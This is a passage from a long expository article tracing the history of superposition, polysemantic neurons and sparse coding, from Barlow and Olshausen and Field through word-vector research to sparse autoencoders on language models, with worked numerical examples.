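Three vectors in a plane are never linearly independent, so neither condition allows a network to store three features in two neurons. The network can still store them if they rarely occur together, for example by using the three directions 120 degrees apart described earlier. Suppose these directions are (1, 0) for a dog, (−0.5, 0.87) for a night scene and (−0.5, −0.87) for snow. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction and applies a ReLU.

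| Features present | Activation vector | Readings for dog, night, snow | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog at strength 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dog at 1, night at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Dog at 1, night at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single feature comes out exactly right, but with two features present the output is wrong, and a weak feature can vanish altogether.

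Compressed sensing is the mathematical theory of when such recovery is possible. Its basic result, usually credited to work by David Donoho and others around 2006, is that a long list of numbers can be recovered from a much shorter list of weighted sums if most of the numbers are zero. The required length of the shorter list depends mainly on how many of the numbers are not zero. For features, this means that the number of dimensions must be at least proportional to the number of features present at once, multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between all features and those present. The directions in any small group must also be close to perpendicular to one another.

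Because of the logarithm, adding possible features requires relatively few extra dimensions. If ten features are present at a time, going from a thousand possible features to a million multiplies the required number of dimensions by only 2.5. Doubling the number of features present at once increases it by nearly as much.

### Words with several senses

The closest precedent came from language processing. A word embedding is a vector that represents a word, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Each word gets a single vector, even a word like "tie", which can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) called words with several meanings "polysemous" and wrote that their senses lie in "linear superposition" within the vector.

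They proved, for a simplified model of how text is produced, that the vector is an average of the vectors the separate senses would have had, weighted by how often each sense occurs. If "tie" meant clothing 60% of the time and a drawn match 40% of the time, its vector would be about 0.6 times the clothing vector plus 0.4 times the match vector.

To test this, Arora and colleagues made artificial words with two known meanings. They took pairs of unrelated words, replaced every occurrence of both words in a pair with one new token, and learned vectors for the new tokens. With ten pairs, the cosine similarity between the predicted and learned vectors was about 0.9, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, it was above 0.7. Two random vectors in 300 dimensions would usually have a similarity close to zero.

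Splitting a real word into its senses is harder, because there are infinitely many ways to write one vector as a sum of others. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by requiring all the words to share one dictionary of about 2,000 directions in the 300-dimensional space, with each word a combination of at most five of them. They found these directions with sparse coding. For "tie", the directions corresponded to clothing, sports seasons, match scores, electrical wiring and, apparently by mistake, opera singers. When the program had to pick a word's true senses out of 20 candidates, it found 75% of them, and 65% of its picks were correct. Graduate students who were not native speakers of English did about as well.

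This is superposition in Smolensky's sense, and also in the sense that mechanistic researchers adopted later, since there are far more directions than dimensions. It differs from the later idea in two ways. First, Arora and colleagues studied ambiguous words and made no claim about coordinates, whereas a polysemantic neuron is an ambiguous coordinate. Second, a word vector is an average over every use of the word in a collection of text, while a network's activation vector is supposed to contain the features of one particular input. The vector for "tie" includes a sense related to opera even when the word appears in a sentence about trousers.

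Other NLP papers soon took up the method. *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017) applies it to automatically built dictionaries of word senses, and *xSense* (2018) describes it as showing that embeddings can be "disentangled" by sparse coding. So by 2018, at least one paper had described overlapping directions in terms of disentanglement.

### What *Toy Models of Superposition* added

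Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, asked whether a network would learn to do this on its own. Most of the group worked at the AI company Anthropic. They generated artificial data, so that they knew the true features. Each feature had some probability of being absent, and otherwise took a random strength between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze n features into m dimensions and then reconstruct them:

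h = Wx, followed by x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of feature strengths, h is the compressed vector, and each column of W is the direction the network assigns to one feature. Training minimised the squared error in each feature, weighted by an importance the researchers chose for it.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how sparse they were. When every feature was always present, it stored only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version of the network without the ReLU never stored more than two, however sparse the features were.

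Without the ReLU, the equations give an error for any overlap between two features, whether their dot product is positive or negative. The ReLU removes the error from a negative overlap when only one feature is present, as in the triangle. The network can also learn a slightly negative b, which cancels the effect of small positive overlaps.

Elhage and colleagues found that networks switched abruptly between arrangements, and a simplified calculation with the triangle shows how this can happen. Suppose three equally important features are each present with probability p, always at strength 1. A network with two dimensions could store two features perfectly and always guess the average, p, for the third, which gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The triangle makes no error when one feature is present, an error of 0.5 when two are, and 3 when all three are, so its expected error is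 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

At p = 0.1 the triangle is much better than leaving out the third feature, with an error of 0.0165 against 0.09. At p = 0.5 it is worse, with 0.56 against 0.25. The errors are equal at p = 1/3, where the better choice switches from the triangle to leaving the feature out. This threshold falls to about p = 0.08 if the third feature matters only a tenth as much as the others.

The researchers saw the same kind of crossover in networks with two features and one dimension, and in larger experiments the features formed pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. In a comment included in the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the smallest case exactly and found that some arrangements shift into others smoothly rather than abruptly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the boundaries looked quite different when other functions replaced the ReLU.

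The last main result was that a network can calculate with features in superposition as well as store them. The network had to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons. The straightforward solution needs two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When features were common, each neuron was used for a single feature. As features became rarer, more neurons were used for several, until all of them were. At intermediate levels of rarity, the same network contained both kinds of neuron, as real networks do.

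Elhage and colleagues called this "computation in superposition". A year earlier, Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021) had described "computing in superposition" as the distinguishing feature of vector symbolic architectures, the field that includes Smolensky's tensor products. The claims differ because a designer chooses the vectors and operations in a vector symbolic architecture, while Elhage and colleagues' network learned to calculate with too few neurons.

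*Toy Models of Superposition* says that feature superposition "isn't a novel idea" and credits earlier interpretability papers, compressed sensing, and research on distributed codes in neuroscience and deep learning. It claims to give what was, to the team's knowledge, the first unambiguous demonstration of superposition in a neural network. Its related-work section discusses Thorpe's codes, disentanglement and compressed sensing at some length. It also lists differences from compressed sensing, such as that a network has to recover the features with one simple layer, whereas compressed sensing allows any algorithm.

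The original version of *Toy Models of Superposition* lists 57 references, none of them by Hinton, Smolensky or Arora. After readers wrote in, the revised version names the work of Arora and colleagues as the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that its authors know of. It also mentions vector symbolic architectures and frames, which generalise the mathematical idea of a basis. Mathematicians who study frames already called the three vectors at 120 degrees the Mercedes-Benz frame.

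The revision also credits Gabriel Goh with extending Arora's idea to other kinds of embeddings, and Goh co-authored the 2020 essay that proposed superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons. The idea may therefore have passed from Arora's group to Olah's through Goh, in which case the 2022 paper was missing a citation and was not an independent rediscovery. Goh's co-authorship supports this but does not prove it.

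The demonstration seems to have been new, but how far it applies to real networks is less certain. Elhage and colleagues expected the basic phenomenon to carry over but were much less sure that the geometry would. In 2026, researchers argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation for early vision models.

### Was it all "entanglement"?

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued that the work on polysemanticity and superposition was less novel than it seemed because other researchers had been studying the same problem under the name "entanglement". His argument was part of a broader criticism that interpretability researchers in AI safety were too insular.

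Casper traced the term to Bengio and colleagues in 2012 and said that enough had since been written about it to fill a survey. He also noted that Arora's group had used both "polysemous" and "superposition" in 2016. He thought that Olah and colleagues' papers of 2017 and 2020 did not engage properly with any of this work. He found that only the 2020 paper mentioned disentanglement, once and without a citation. He thought that Olah and his colleagues probably knew the literature, and he called the discussion in *Toy Models of Superposition* much more thorough. But by then, he argued, two groups were working on the same problems under different names.

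One possible defence of the earlier papers is that research on disentanglement mostly concerned autoencoders, while Olah and colleagues studied image classifiers. Casper agreed about this difference but didn't see why it mattered, since an autoencoder's encoder can also supply the features for a classifier. He has a strong case on the citations, because "entanglement" was the more common term in deep learning in 2020 and the 2020 essay gave readers no reference to follow.

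"Polysemantic" and "entangled" mean nearly the same thing, so his claim that the ideas are the same is half right. Superposition is different because it requires more features than dimensions. Network B is entangled, because both its neurons respond to dogs and to night scenes. But it has no more features than dimensions, so there is no superposition, and a rotation separates the features completely.

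No rotation can align the triangle's three directions with two axes, so at least one neuron has to respond to more than one feature. Any network in superposition is therefore entangled in its neuron basis, but a network can also be entangled without superposition. A method that finds the right rotation solves the problem for network B but not for the triangle.

This difference matters in practice because research on disentanglement almost always assumes a small number of important factors, usually far fewer than the model has dimensions, according to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*. Methods built on that assumption handle the easier case. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition might be one reason disentanglement is so difficult, which would make no sense if the two were the same.

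Some of the confusion comes from the word "superposition". In quantum mechanics, a system is in a superposition if its state is a combination of the states that an instrument can observe. This definition doesn't require one thing to outnumber another. The same post quotes the researcher Jason Gross making this point. By that definition, network B is in superposition too, and Casper's equation would be nearly correct.

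Still, someone who read the 2020 essay and treated polysemantic neurons as a new puzzle could easily have missed a useful result from the older literature, Locatello and colleagues' proof that data alone cannot identify the right axes.

### Composition and superposition

Olah's May 2023 note on distributed representations does not mention Casper. It discusses how superposition relates to the distributed representations of the 1980s, which Olah said people often asked about. He wrote that the older term had covered two different strategies, which he called composition and superposition.

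Thorpe's semi-local code is an example of composition. It represents a green square by combining a neuron for green with a neuron for squares, and each neuron has one clear meaning. The highly distributed code uses superposition, representing 16 objects with four neurons by giving each object its own pattern. Thorpe had placed these codes on a single scale from local to distributed, while Olah treated them as different in kind.

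Both strategies use the same limited set of activation patterns, so more of one means less of the other. Four on/off neurons have 16 possible patterns. If features can occur in any combination, four features need all 16 patterns, one for each combination. The same patterns could instead stand for 16 different things if only one is ever present at a time, but then the network can't represent two of them together. For example, if a red circle is 0011 and a blue square is 0101, turning on the neurons for both gives 0111, which already stands for something else.

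Composition also limits what the next layer can distinguish with a weighted sum. Suppose a neuron in that layer should respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. With the semi-local code, the scores of the two wanted objects add up to the weights for black, circle, white and triangle. The scores of the two unwanted objects have the same total, so no threshold can separate the two pairs. The local code makes this easy because every object has its own neuron.

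Olah explained that networks can mix the strategies when features are sparse. If most combinations never occur, the patterns that would have represented them can represent other features. He described this as an informal version of a central result in compressed sensing. Thorpe's semi-distributed code is an example, since colours and shapes still combine, but the four colours share neurons with each other, as do the four shapes.

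The note also mentions a third way for a representation to be distributed: it may simply be a rotated version of one that is not. Olah called this trivial and set it aside because rotation leaves the geometry unchanged. Yet rotation was the main problem disentanglement researchers had spent years on, while they treated the main difficulty in mechanistic interpretability as a side issue. Rotation is trivial for someone who knows which rotation was applied, but the disentanglement results concerned cases where it is unknown.

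Olah claimed no novelty for the distinction. He thought it quite possible that neuroscientists or connectionists had made it before, and he asked readers to send him references. In *Local versus distributed*, Spratling (2005) had complained that the terms "local" and "distributed" describe neural codes poorly and that the field needed a better taxonomy. The philosopher Tim van Gelder had discussed several meanings of "distributed" in 1991, and the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations* includes coarse coding among them. *Distributed vs. local representation* describes another, in which a single pattern or set of weights holds many items at once. This is close to what Olah meant by superposition.

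## How did sparse coding get from the visual cortex to language models?

When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, no rotation can separate them, so researchers need a method that finds an overcomplete set of directions. Around 2022, interpretability researchers settled on sparse coding. Neuroscientists had developed it in the 1990s to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and NLP researchers had applied it to word vectors since 2012. Citations connect most of these steps, and some of the steps without a citation are linked by a person who worked on both.

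### Economy of impulses

In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), Horace Barlow suggested that the relays along a sensory pathway recode messages to use as few nerve impulses as possible, on average, while losing little information. A relay can do this by using outputs with few impulses for common messages and outputs with more impulses for rare ones. This principle of redundancy reduction later influenced the β-VAE.

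His simplest example has two nerve fibres, A and B, entering a relay and two leaving it. Suppose neither input fires 80% of the time, A fires alone 10%, both fire 9%, and B fires alone 1%. Passing the signals on unchanged would take 0.29 impulses on average. A more economical code sends no impulses in the most common case, two when B fires alone, and one in each of the other cases, for an average of 0.21. One of the output fibres then fires exactly when A and B differ, which neither input fibre signals alone.

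Barlow also noted that the sensory areas of the cortex have far more cells than incoming fibres. He speculated that this surplus might allow a few active cells, or even one, to represent everything an animal senses at a given moment.

Forty years later, Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, decided that he had put too much emphasis on compression. The two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, while the primary visual cortex alone has about a billion neurons, so redundancy probably increases on the way to the cortex. A compressed code also keeps many neurons active for every input, which makes it hard to estimate how often any particular thing occurs, and a brain needs such estimates to learn. Barlow concluded that a code should make hidden regularities explicit instead of removing them. This revised argument suits sparse coding with a large dictionary better than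 the original did, because such a code can have many more elements than the input it describes.

### Learning a dictionary from photographs

Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges or bars at a particular location, orientation and scale. In 1996, Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* set out to show that a preference for sparseness is enough to produce such responses. It cited Barlow, though for a 1989 paper. PCA had already failed to produce these responses, because when applied to photographs it mostly finds patterns that spread across the whole image and match no known cell's responses.

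Their method looks for a dictionary of patterns that can describe any small patch of a photograph using only a few patterns at a time. A companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), writes the quantity to minimise as

E = Σ [I(x,y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x,y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σᵢ)

Here I(x,y) is the brightness of the patch at one pixel, φᵢ is a pattern in the dictionary, and the coefficient aᵢ is the amount of that pattern in the patch. The first term is the reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between the patch and the weighted sum of patterns, summed over all pixels. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which divides each coefficient by its typical size, σᵢ, and penalizes every active one. The number λ sets how much extra error is acceptable in return for a sparser description.

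Olshausen and Field tried three functions for the penalty S, including the absolute value, and all gave similar results. Suppose two coefficients could be either (1, 0) or (0.71, 0.71). The absolute values add up to 1 in the first case and 1.41 in the second, so the penalty is lower when all the activity is in one coefficient. The sum of squares is the same in both cases, so if S penalised squares instead, rotated dictionaries would have the same penalty.

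The penalty also amounts to an assumption about how the coefficients are distributed, as George Harpur pointed out to Olshausen and Field. An absolute-value penalty corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which is non-Gaussian, as ICA requires.

Neither the patterns nor the coefficients are known at the start, so the algorithm alternates between them. For each patch, it holds the patterns fixed and adjusts the coefficients until the cost stops falling. After many patches, it changes each pattern slightly:

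Δφᵢ = η⟨(I − Î)aᵢ⟩

Here Î is the reconstructed patch, η is a small step size, and the angle brackets mean an average over patches. Each pattern moves towards what the reconstruction missed, in proportion to how active the pattern was at the time.

If the penalty applied to the raw coefficients, doubling the length of every pattern and halving every coefficient would make the code look sparser without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, Olshausen and Field adjusted the length of each pattern so that all the coefficients kept the same variance. Later versions of the method have similar rules.

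Olshausen and Field first tested their sparse coding algorithm on artificial images made from known sparse patterns, and it recovered the patterns even when they overlapped. They then used it to learn 192 patterns from 16-by-16-pixel patches of ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest, with about 400,000 presentations. The vast majority of the learned patterns were small, oriented and specific to one scale, like the preferred stimuli of simple cells.

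The match was good but not exact. The learned patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for the cells. They allowed a sparser code than random patterns did. The kurtosis of the coefficients rose from 7 to 20, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. Olshausen and Field acknowledged that they had not explained some other properties of simple cells, such as their preference for a direction of movement, or the more complex responses of neurons further along the visual pathway.

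The dictionary had fewer patterns than the patches had pixels, but the algorithm allowed for larger dictionaries. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) focused on codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, which is the case that matters for superposition.

### Faster ways to find the code

Engineers soon wanted dictionaries for compressing and denoising images. Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published K-SVD in 2006, citing Olshausen and Field. K-SVD keeps the alternation but directly limits the number of active elements, and it updates the dictionary one element at a time, together with the coefficients that use that element. Another algorithm, FISTA (2009), speeds up the search for the coefficients. Arora's group later used K-SVD to find word senses, also citing Olshausen and Field, and the first sparse coding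 work on BERT used FISTA.

Even a fast search must be repeated for every input. From 2006 onwards, Yann LeCun's group at New York University worked on avoiding this by training an encoder, a small network that estimates the coefficients in one pass. A sparse autoencoder combines an encoder with a dictionary that turns the coefficients back into data.

The shortcut is less accurate when directions overlap. In the two-neuron layer with three directions 120 degrees apart, a dog and a night scene at full strength produce the vector (0.5, 0.87), and a single round of dot products gives each of them half strength. Sparse coding with non-negative coefficients and a small penalty finds values close to 1 for both, because this combination reproduces the vector with the lowest penalty. If negative values were allowed, snow at −1 would have an even lower penalty. An encoder can learn better weights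 than the directions themselves, but in this example no single layer of weighted sums followed by a ReLU can get every feature on its own and every pair right.

Researchers tried other ways to make autoencoders sparse. Andrew Ng's lecture notes from 2011 describe a penalty that keeps each unit's average activity over the whole data set near a low target. A unit can meet such a target without ever being inactive. For example, it can reach an average of 0.5 over four inputs by being half active on all of them.

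In 2013, Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced the k-sparse autoencoder, which keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, the activations 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.9, 0.4, 0 and 0. This lets researchers choose the sparsity directly instead of tuning the weight λ of an absolute-value penalty, which also shrinks the activations that remain.

### Spotting the odd word out

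In language processing, the aim was to make word vectors readable. To measure this, researchers borrowed the word intrusion test, which Jonathan Chang and colleagues had introduced in 2009 for models that sort documents by topic. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) used a version for word vectors. A judge sees five words in random order and tries to pick out the intruder. Four words have the highest values on one coordinate. The intruder is in the bottom half on that coordinate but in the top 10% on another. In one set, "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder was "identity". If the coordinate has a clear meaning, the intruder should be easy to spot. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

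Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell had used such a test in 2012 on word vectors they made with non-negative sparse coding. Klindt and colleagues report that judges scored 46.33% on vectors from singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, and 92.33% on the sparse ones. The two kinds of vector predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, so the main advantage of the sparse vectors was that they were easier to interpret.

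Faruqui and colleagues started from existing word vectors instead. They turned 300-dimensional vectors from GloVe, a widely used method, into 3,000-dimensional vectors in which 91% of the coordinates were zero. They cited both Murphy's work and Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper, and minimised the same two terms plus a small extra penalty on the size of the dictionary elements. Their main goal was practical, since many language-processing systems still relied on sparse features. The new vectors scored an average of 4.2 points higher than the originals on a set of standard tasks.

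They also tested readability with three judges and four kinds of word vector. Accuracy rose from 57% to 71%, and agreement between the judges rose from 70% to 77%. (The paper's text mistakenly describes the first increase as one in agreement.)

Two years later, *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) replaced the search for coefficients with an autoencoder whose equations are close to those of later SAEs. It took a weighted sum of the input, added a bias, applied a ReLU modified to cap values at 1, and reconstructed the input with a second weighted sum. It had 1,000 hidden units for 300-dimensional vectors.

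Subramanian and colleagues used a sparsity penalty that combined a version of Ng's average with the term z(1 − z), which is zero only when an activation z is 0 or 1. This term discourages units from always being half active, since it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when z is 0.5. They also tried the absolute-value penalty, but it produced less coherent groups of words at the same reconstruction error.

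| Work | Dense vectors | Accuracy on dense vectors | Accuracy on sparse vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell | Singular value decomposition | 46.33% | 92.33% |
| Faruqui and colleagues | Average of four kinds | 57% | 71% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe | 22.97% | 68.35% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | word2vec | 26.08% | 74.83% |

Scores from different rows are not comparable. When Subramanian and colleagues ran Faruqui's method in their own test, it scored only 28.18% on GloVe and 41.75% on word2vec, another popular set of word vectors. Faruqui's group tested the 25 coordinates with the highest variance for each kind of vector, while Subramanian's tested 300 at random. Subramanian's group also tuned their own method with an automatic measure of coherence known to track human judgement, whereas Faruqui's method was tuned on a word similarity task. These choices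 may account for part of the difference between the two methods. The improvement over dense vectors is better supported, since all three groups found it.

*SPINE* cites Murphy, Faruqui, Ng, and Makhzani and Frey, but not Olshausen and Field. So by 2017, a reader could learn to build a sparse autoencoder for language without being pointed to their work on vision.

### One dictionary for all of BERT

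Unlike a GloVe word vector, a transformer's vector for a word changes from layer to layer as the model takes in the context. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied sparse coding to these vectors in BERT, Google's 2018 language model. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so they expected the same elements to persist across layers and trained one overcomplete dictionary on all the layers together. Klindt and colleagues see a similarity to crosscoders, a kind of SAE from 2024 that also covers several layers at once.

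One dictionary element responded to "left" as a verb, as in "he left the building". In the input layer, its coefficient was about the same for every sense of the word. By layer 4, that coefficient alone distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score of 96.5% (F1 combines precision and recall). A version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech scored 96.3%.

Elements that became active in later layers tended to capture larger patterns. One responded to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as inches converted to centimetres. At layer 6, none of the 200 inputs that activated it most had this pattern, but at layer 10, 95.5% did. Another responded to repeated passages, whatever the words were.

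Yun and colleagues also checked some of their interpretations by editing the text. For an element that seemed to detect strings of adjectives, the original sentence gave a coefficient of 9.5. Replacing its adjectives with different ones gave 9.2, with negative ones 8.2, and with neutral ones 6.2, while an unrelated sentence gave 0. This is good evidence about what activates the element, but it doesn't show whether BERT uses it. To test that, they would have had to change the coefficient inside the model and see whether the output changed.

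The 2021 paper cites Faruqui and Arora but not Olshausen and Field's papers from the 1990s, even though Bruno Olshausen was a co-author, along with LeCun. Olshausen and Yubei Chen had also worked together on a 2019 paper that applied dictionary learning to ordinary word vectors, so by 2021 a founder of sparse coding had helped apply it to language models.

### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

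Interpretability researchers had a more specific reason to use sparse coding. If *Toy Models of Superposition* was right, language models themselves stored sparse features in overlapping directions, and a sparse dictionary might recover them.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried this with sparse autoencoders in December 2022. According to *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, the method worked on simulated data but less well on real models. The simulated test resembled Olshausen and Field's test on artificial images. The researchers knew the true features, so they could find the learned direction closest to each one and average the similarities.

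According to the replication, Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had also reproduced the result. The replication's planned next steps were to move on to small transformers and to use automated interpretability, in which one language model describes what activates a feature and then tries to predict the feature's activity from that description.

In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, trained sparse autoencoders on small language models. The learned features got better automated interpretability scores than individual neurons or the directions found by PCA and ICA. They cited Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper and Yun's work on BERT.

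Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) published *Towards Monosemanticity* a few weeks later. The Anthropic team had first tried to train language models with so few neurons active at once that superposition could not occur. The neurons were still polysemantic, and a small calculation explains why. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and exactly one of four equally likely features is present, each of which determines a different next word. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts the next word perfectly when that feature is present and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always guesses between two words, which gives a lower average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

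So the team left the model unchanged and decomposed its activations afterwards. They tried several classic dictionary learning algorithms before choosing a sparse autoencoder, partly because it could handle much more data. They also worried that an iterative algorithm might be too powerful and recover features that the network itself cannot use, since the network has only simple layers to process its activations. The encoder's weakness in the triangle example is therefore partly an advantage if the aim is to find features the model can use.

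Bricken and colleagues say that the decomposition "is not new" and credit both Sharkey's report and Cunningham's paper. They describe that line of work as independent of their own, although Bricken had already replicated the Conjecture result.

Bricken also knew the neuroscience. His doctoral thesis at Harvard, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), includes the Anthropic paper as one chapter. Another chapter shows that adding noise while training a network on small photographs makes its activity sparse and gives it edge detectors much like those Olshausen and Field found.

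### The two objectives side by side

For an activation vector x, the Anthropic autoencoder computes its coefficients f and its reconstruction x̂ as

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = b_d + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The dictionary elements dᵢ are directions in activation space. Wₑ holds the encoder's weights, and b_d and bₑ are learned offsets. The ReLU keeps the coefficients from being negative, so their sum equals the sum of their absolute values. This objective is therefore Olshausen and Field's with the absolute value as S, apart from the offset and the scaling by σᵢ.

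| Part of the method | Olshausen and Field, 1996 | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Earlier example of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Weighted sum of dictionary elements | The same, plus an offset | |
| Error | Squared difference | Squared difference | |
| Sparsity penalty | Absolute value, among other options | Absolute value | |
| Length of elements | Adjusted to equalise the coefficients' variance | Fixed at 1 | |
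| Sign of coefficients | Positive or negative | Never negative | Non-negative sparse coding, 2002 |
| Finding the coefficients | Repeated adjustment for each input | One pass through an encoder | Sparse autoencoders, from 2006 |
| Data | Patches of photographs | Activations of a language model | Yun and colleagues, 2021 |
| Largest dictionary | 192 elements | 131,072 elements | |
| Training examples | About 400,000 | 8 billion | |

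Every change to the mathematics had a precedent, as did the use of language models. The scale was new, and it mattered. Bricken and colleagues found that training on more data made the features sharper and easier to interpret, even in a language model with only one layer and 512 neurons.

They could also run a test that was not possible with photographs. A patch of a photograph has no next layer, so changing a coefficient in its sparse code changes only the reconstruction. In a language model, later computation depends on the activations, so a researcher can alter one feature and see how the output changes. When the team held a feature for Arabic script at a high value, the model produced Arabic text, and when they removed the feature, the model's next-word probabilities changed. Because the autoencoder had been trained only on the activations, these effects on the output were independent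 evidence that the model used the feature. Cunningham and colleagues also ran causal tests, on a task in which the model must work out which of two people a sentence refers to.

Interpretability researchers also automated the description of features. The word-vector researchers had paid people to judge a few hundred coordinates, which would be impractical for a dictionary with millions of elements. In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues built circuits out of SAE features instead of neurons. They used these circuits to find and remove gender-related features in a classifier meant to identify people's professions.

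Two papers that year extended the method to much larger commercial models. Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made the model bring the bridge into unrelated conversations. At OpenAI, Leo Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. They replaced the absolute-value penalty with Makhzani and Frey's rule of keeping the k largest activations, citing the 2013 paper. Gao's co-authors included Gabriel Goh, who had extended Arora's work on word senses, and Alec Radford, who had done arithmetic on the latent vectors of GANs in 2015.

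In 2026 SAEs are still a common way to explore a model when researchers do not know which features to look for, but expectations are lower than they were in 2024. Bricken and colleagues looked for a simple number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, but did not find a satisfactory one. Researchers now judge SAEs more by whether they beat simpler methods at useful tasks, and the results have often been disappointing. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, prompting steered a model's output better than SAEs did, and the difference between two average activation vectors detected concepts better. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority after simple probes did better at recognising harmful requests. These comparisons used concepts that someone had already named and could supply examples of, so they are weaker evidence about the search for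 unknown features. That search is closer to what Olshausen and Field did when they trained on photographs without telling the algorithm to look for edges.

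## Are single neurons the right units, and why does the answer keep changing?

Interpretability researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In 2026, after SAEs had disappointed many of them, several groups returned to neurons in language models and reported that most were interpretable after all. Neuroscientists and vision researchers had made similar reversals. Sometimes new evidence caused the reversal, but often researchers had changed what they compared neurons with, or which part of a neuron's behaviour they looked at.

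### Single cells and populations

In *Single Units and Sensation: A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology?* (1972), Horace Barlow proposed that perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. In his proposal, a higher firing rate means that the thing is more likely to be present. He thought that representing a whole scene took a number of these "cardinal cells" active together, not just one. This amounts to a sparse code whose dictionary elements are single neurons.

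The best-known support came in 2005, when Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. But the researchers could show each patient only about a hundred pictures, so they could not tell what else these neurons might respond to. In a later session, the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who appeared with her in *Friends*, so it is debatable whether the neuron represented one concept or two.

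Other neuroscientists found neurons that are of little use alone. Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues showed in the 1980s that a neuron in a monkey's motor cortex fires most when the arm moves in one direction, but nearly as much for neighbouring directions. A neuron that prefers movement to the right fires equally for movements 45 degrees above and below it, so telling them apart requires a second neuron, such as one that prefers upward movement. Adding up the preferred directions of many neurons, each weighted by its firing rate, gave a good estimate of the actual movement. Each neuron in this population code still has an easily stated meaning, so the result limits Barlow's doctrine without refuting it.

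Mixed selectivity is a harder problem for the doctrine. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues analysed neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys remembering two pictures and their order. Many neurons responded to combinations of task variables. The researchers removed each neuron's average response to any single variable and could still decode the variables from the population's remaining activity. When the monkeys made mistakes, the activity spread over fewer dimensions, which suggests that the mixing helped them do the task.

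Suppose a later neuron should fire when a scene contains a dog or is set at night, but not both. No weighted sum of a dog neuron and a night neuron can do this with a single threshold. Adding a third neuron that fires only for dogs at night solves the problem, because dog plus night minus twice the third neuron gives 1 when exactly one of the two is present and 0 otherwise. The brain may therefore benefit from neurons that experimenters find awkward to describe, even when it has plenty of neurons.

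### Random directions in vision models

Christian Szegedy and colleagues brought the question to deep learning in 2013 in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, the paper that also made adversarial examples famous. They found the held-out images that most activated a single unit in an image classifier, then did the same for a random weighted sum of the units in that layer. In each case, the images seemed to share a theme, such as a type of stroke in handwritten digits. They concluded that meaning lies in the layer's activation space as a whole and that individual units have no special status.

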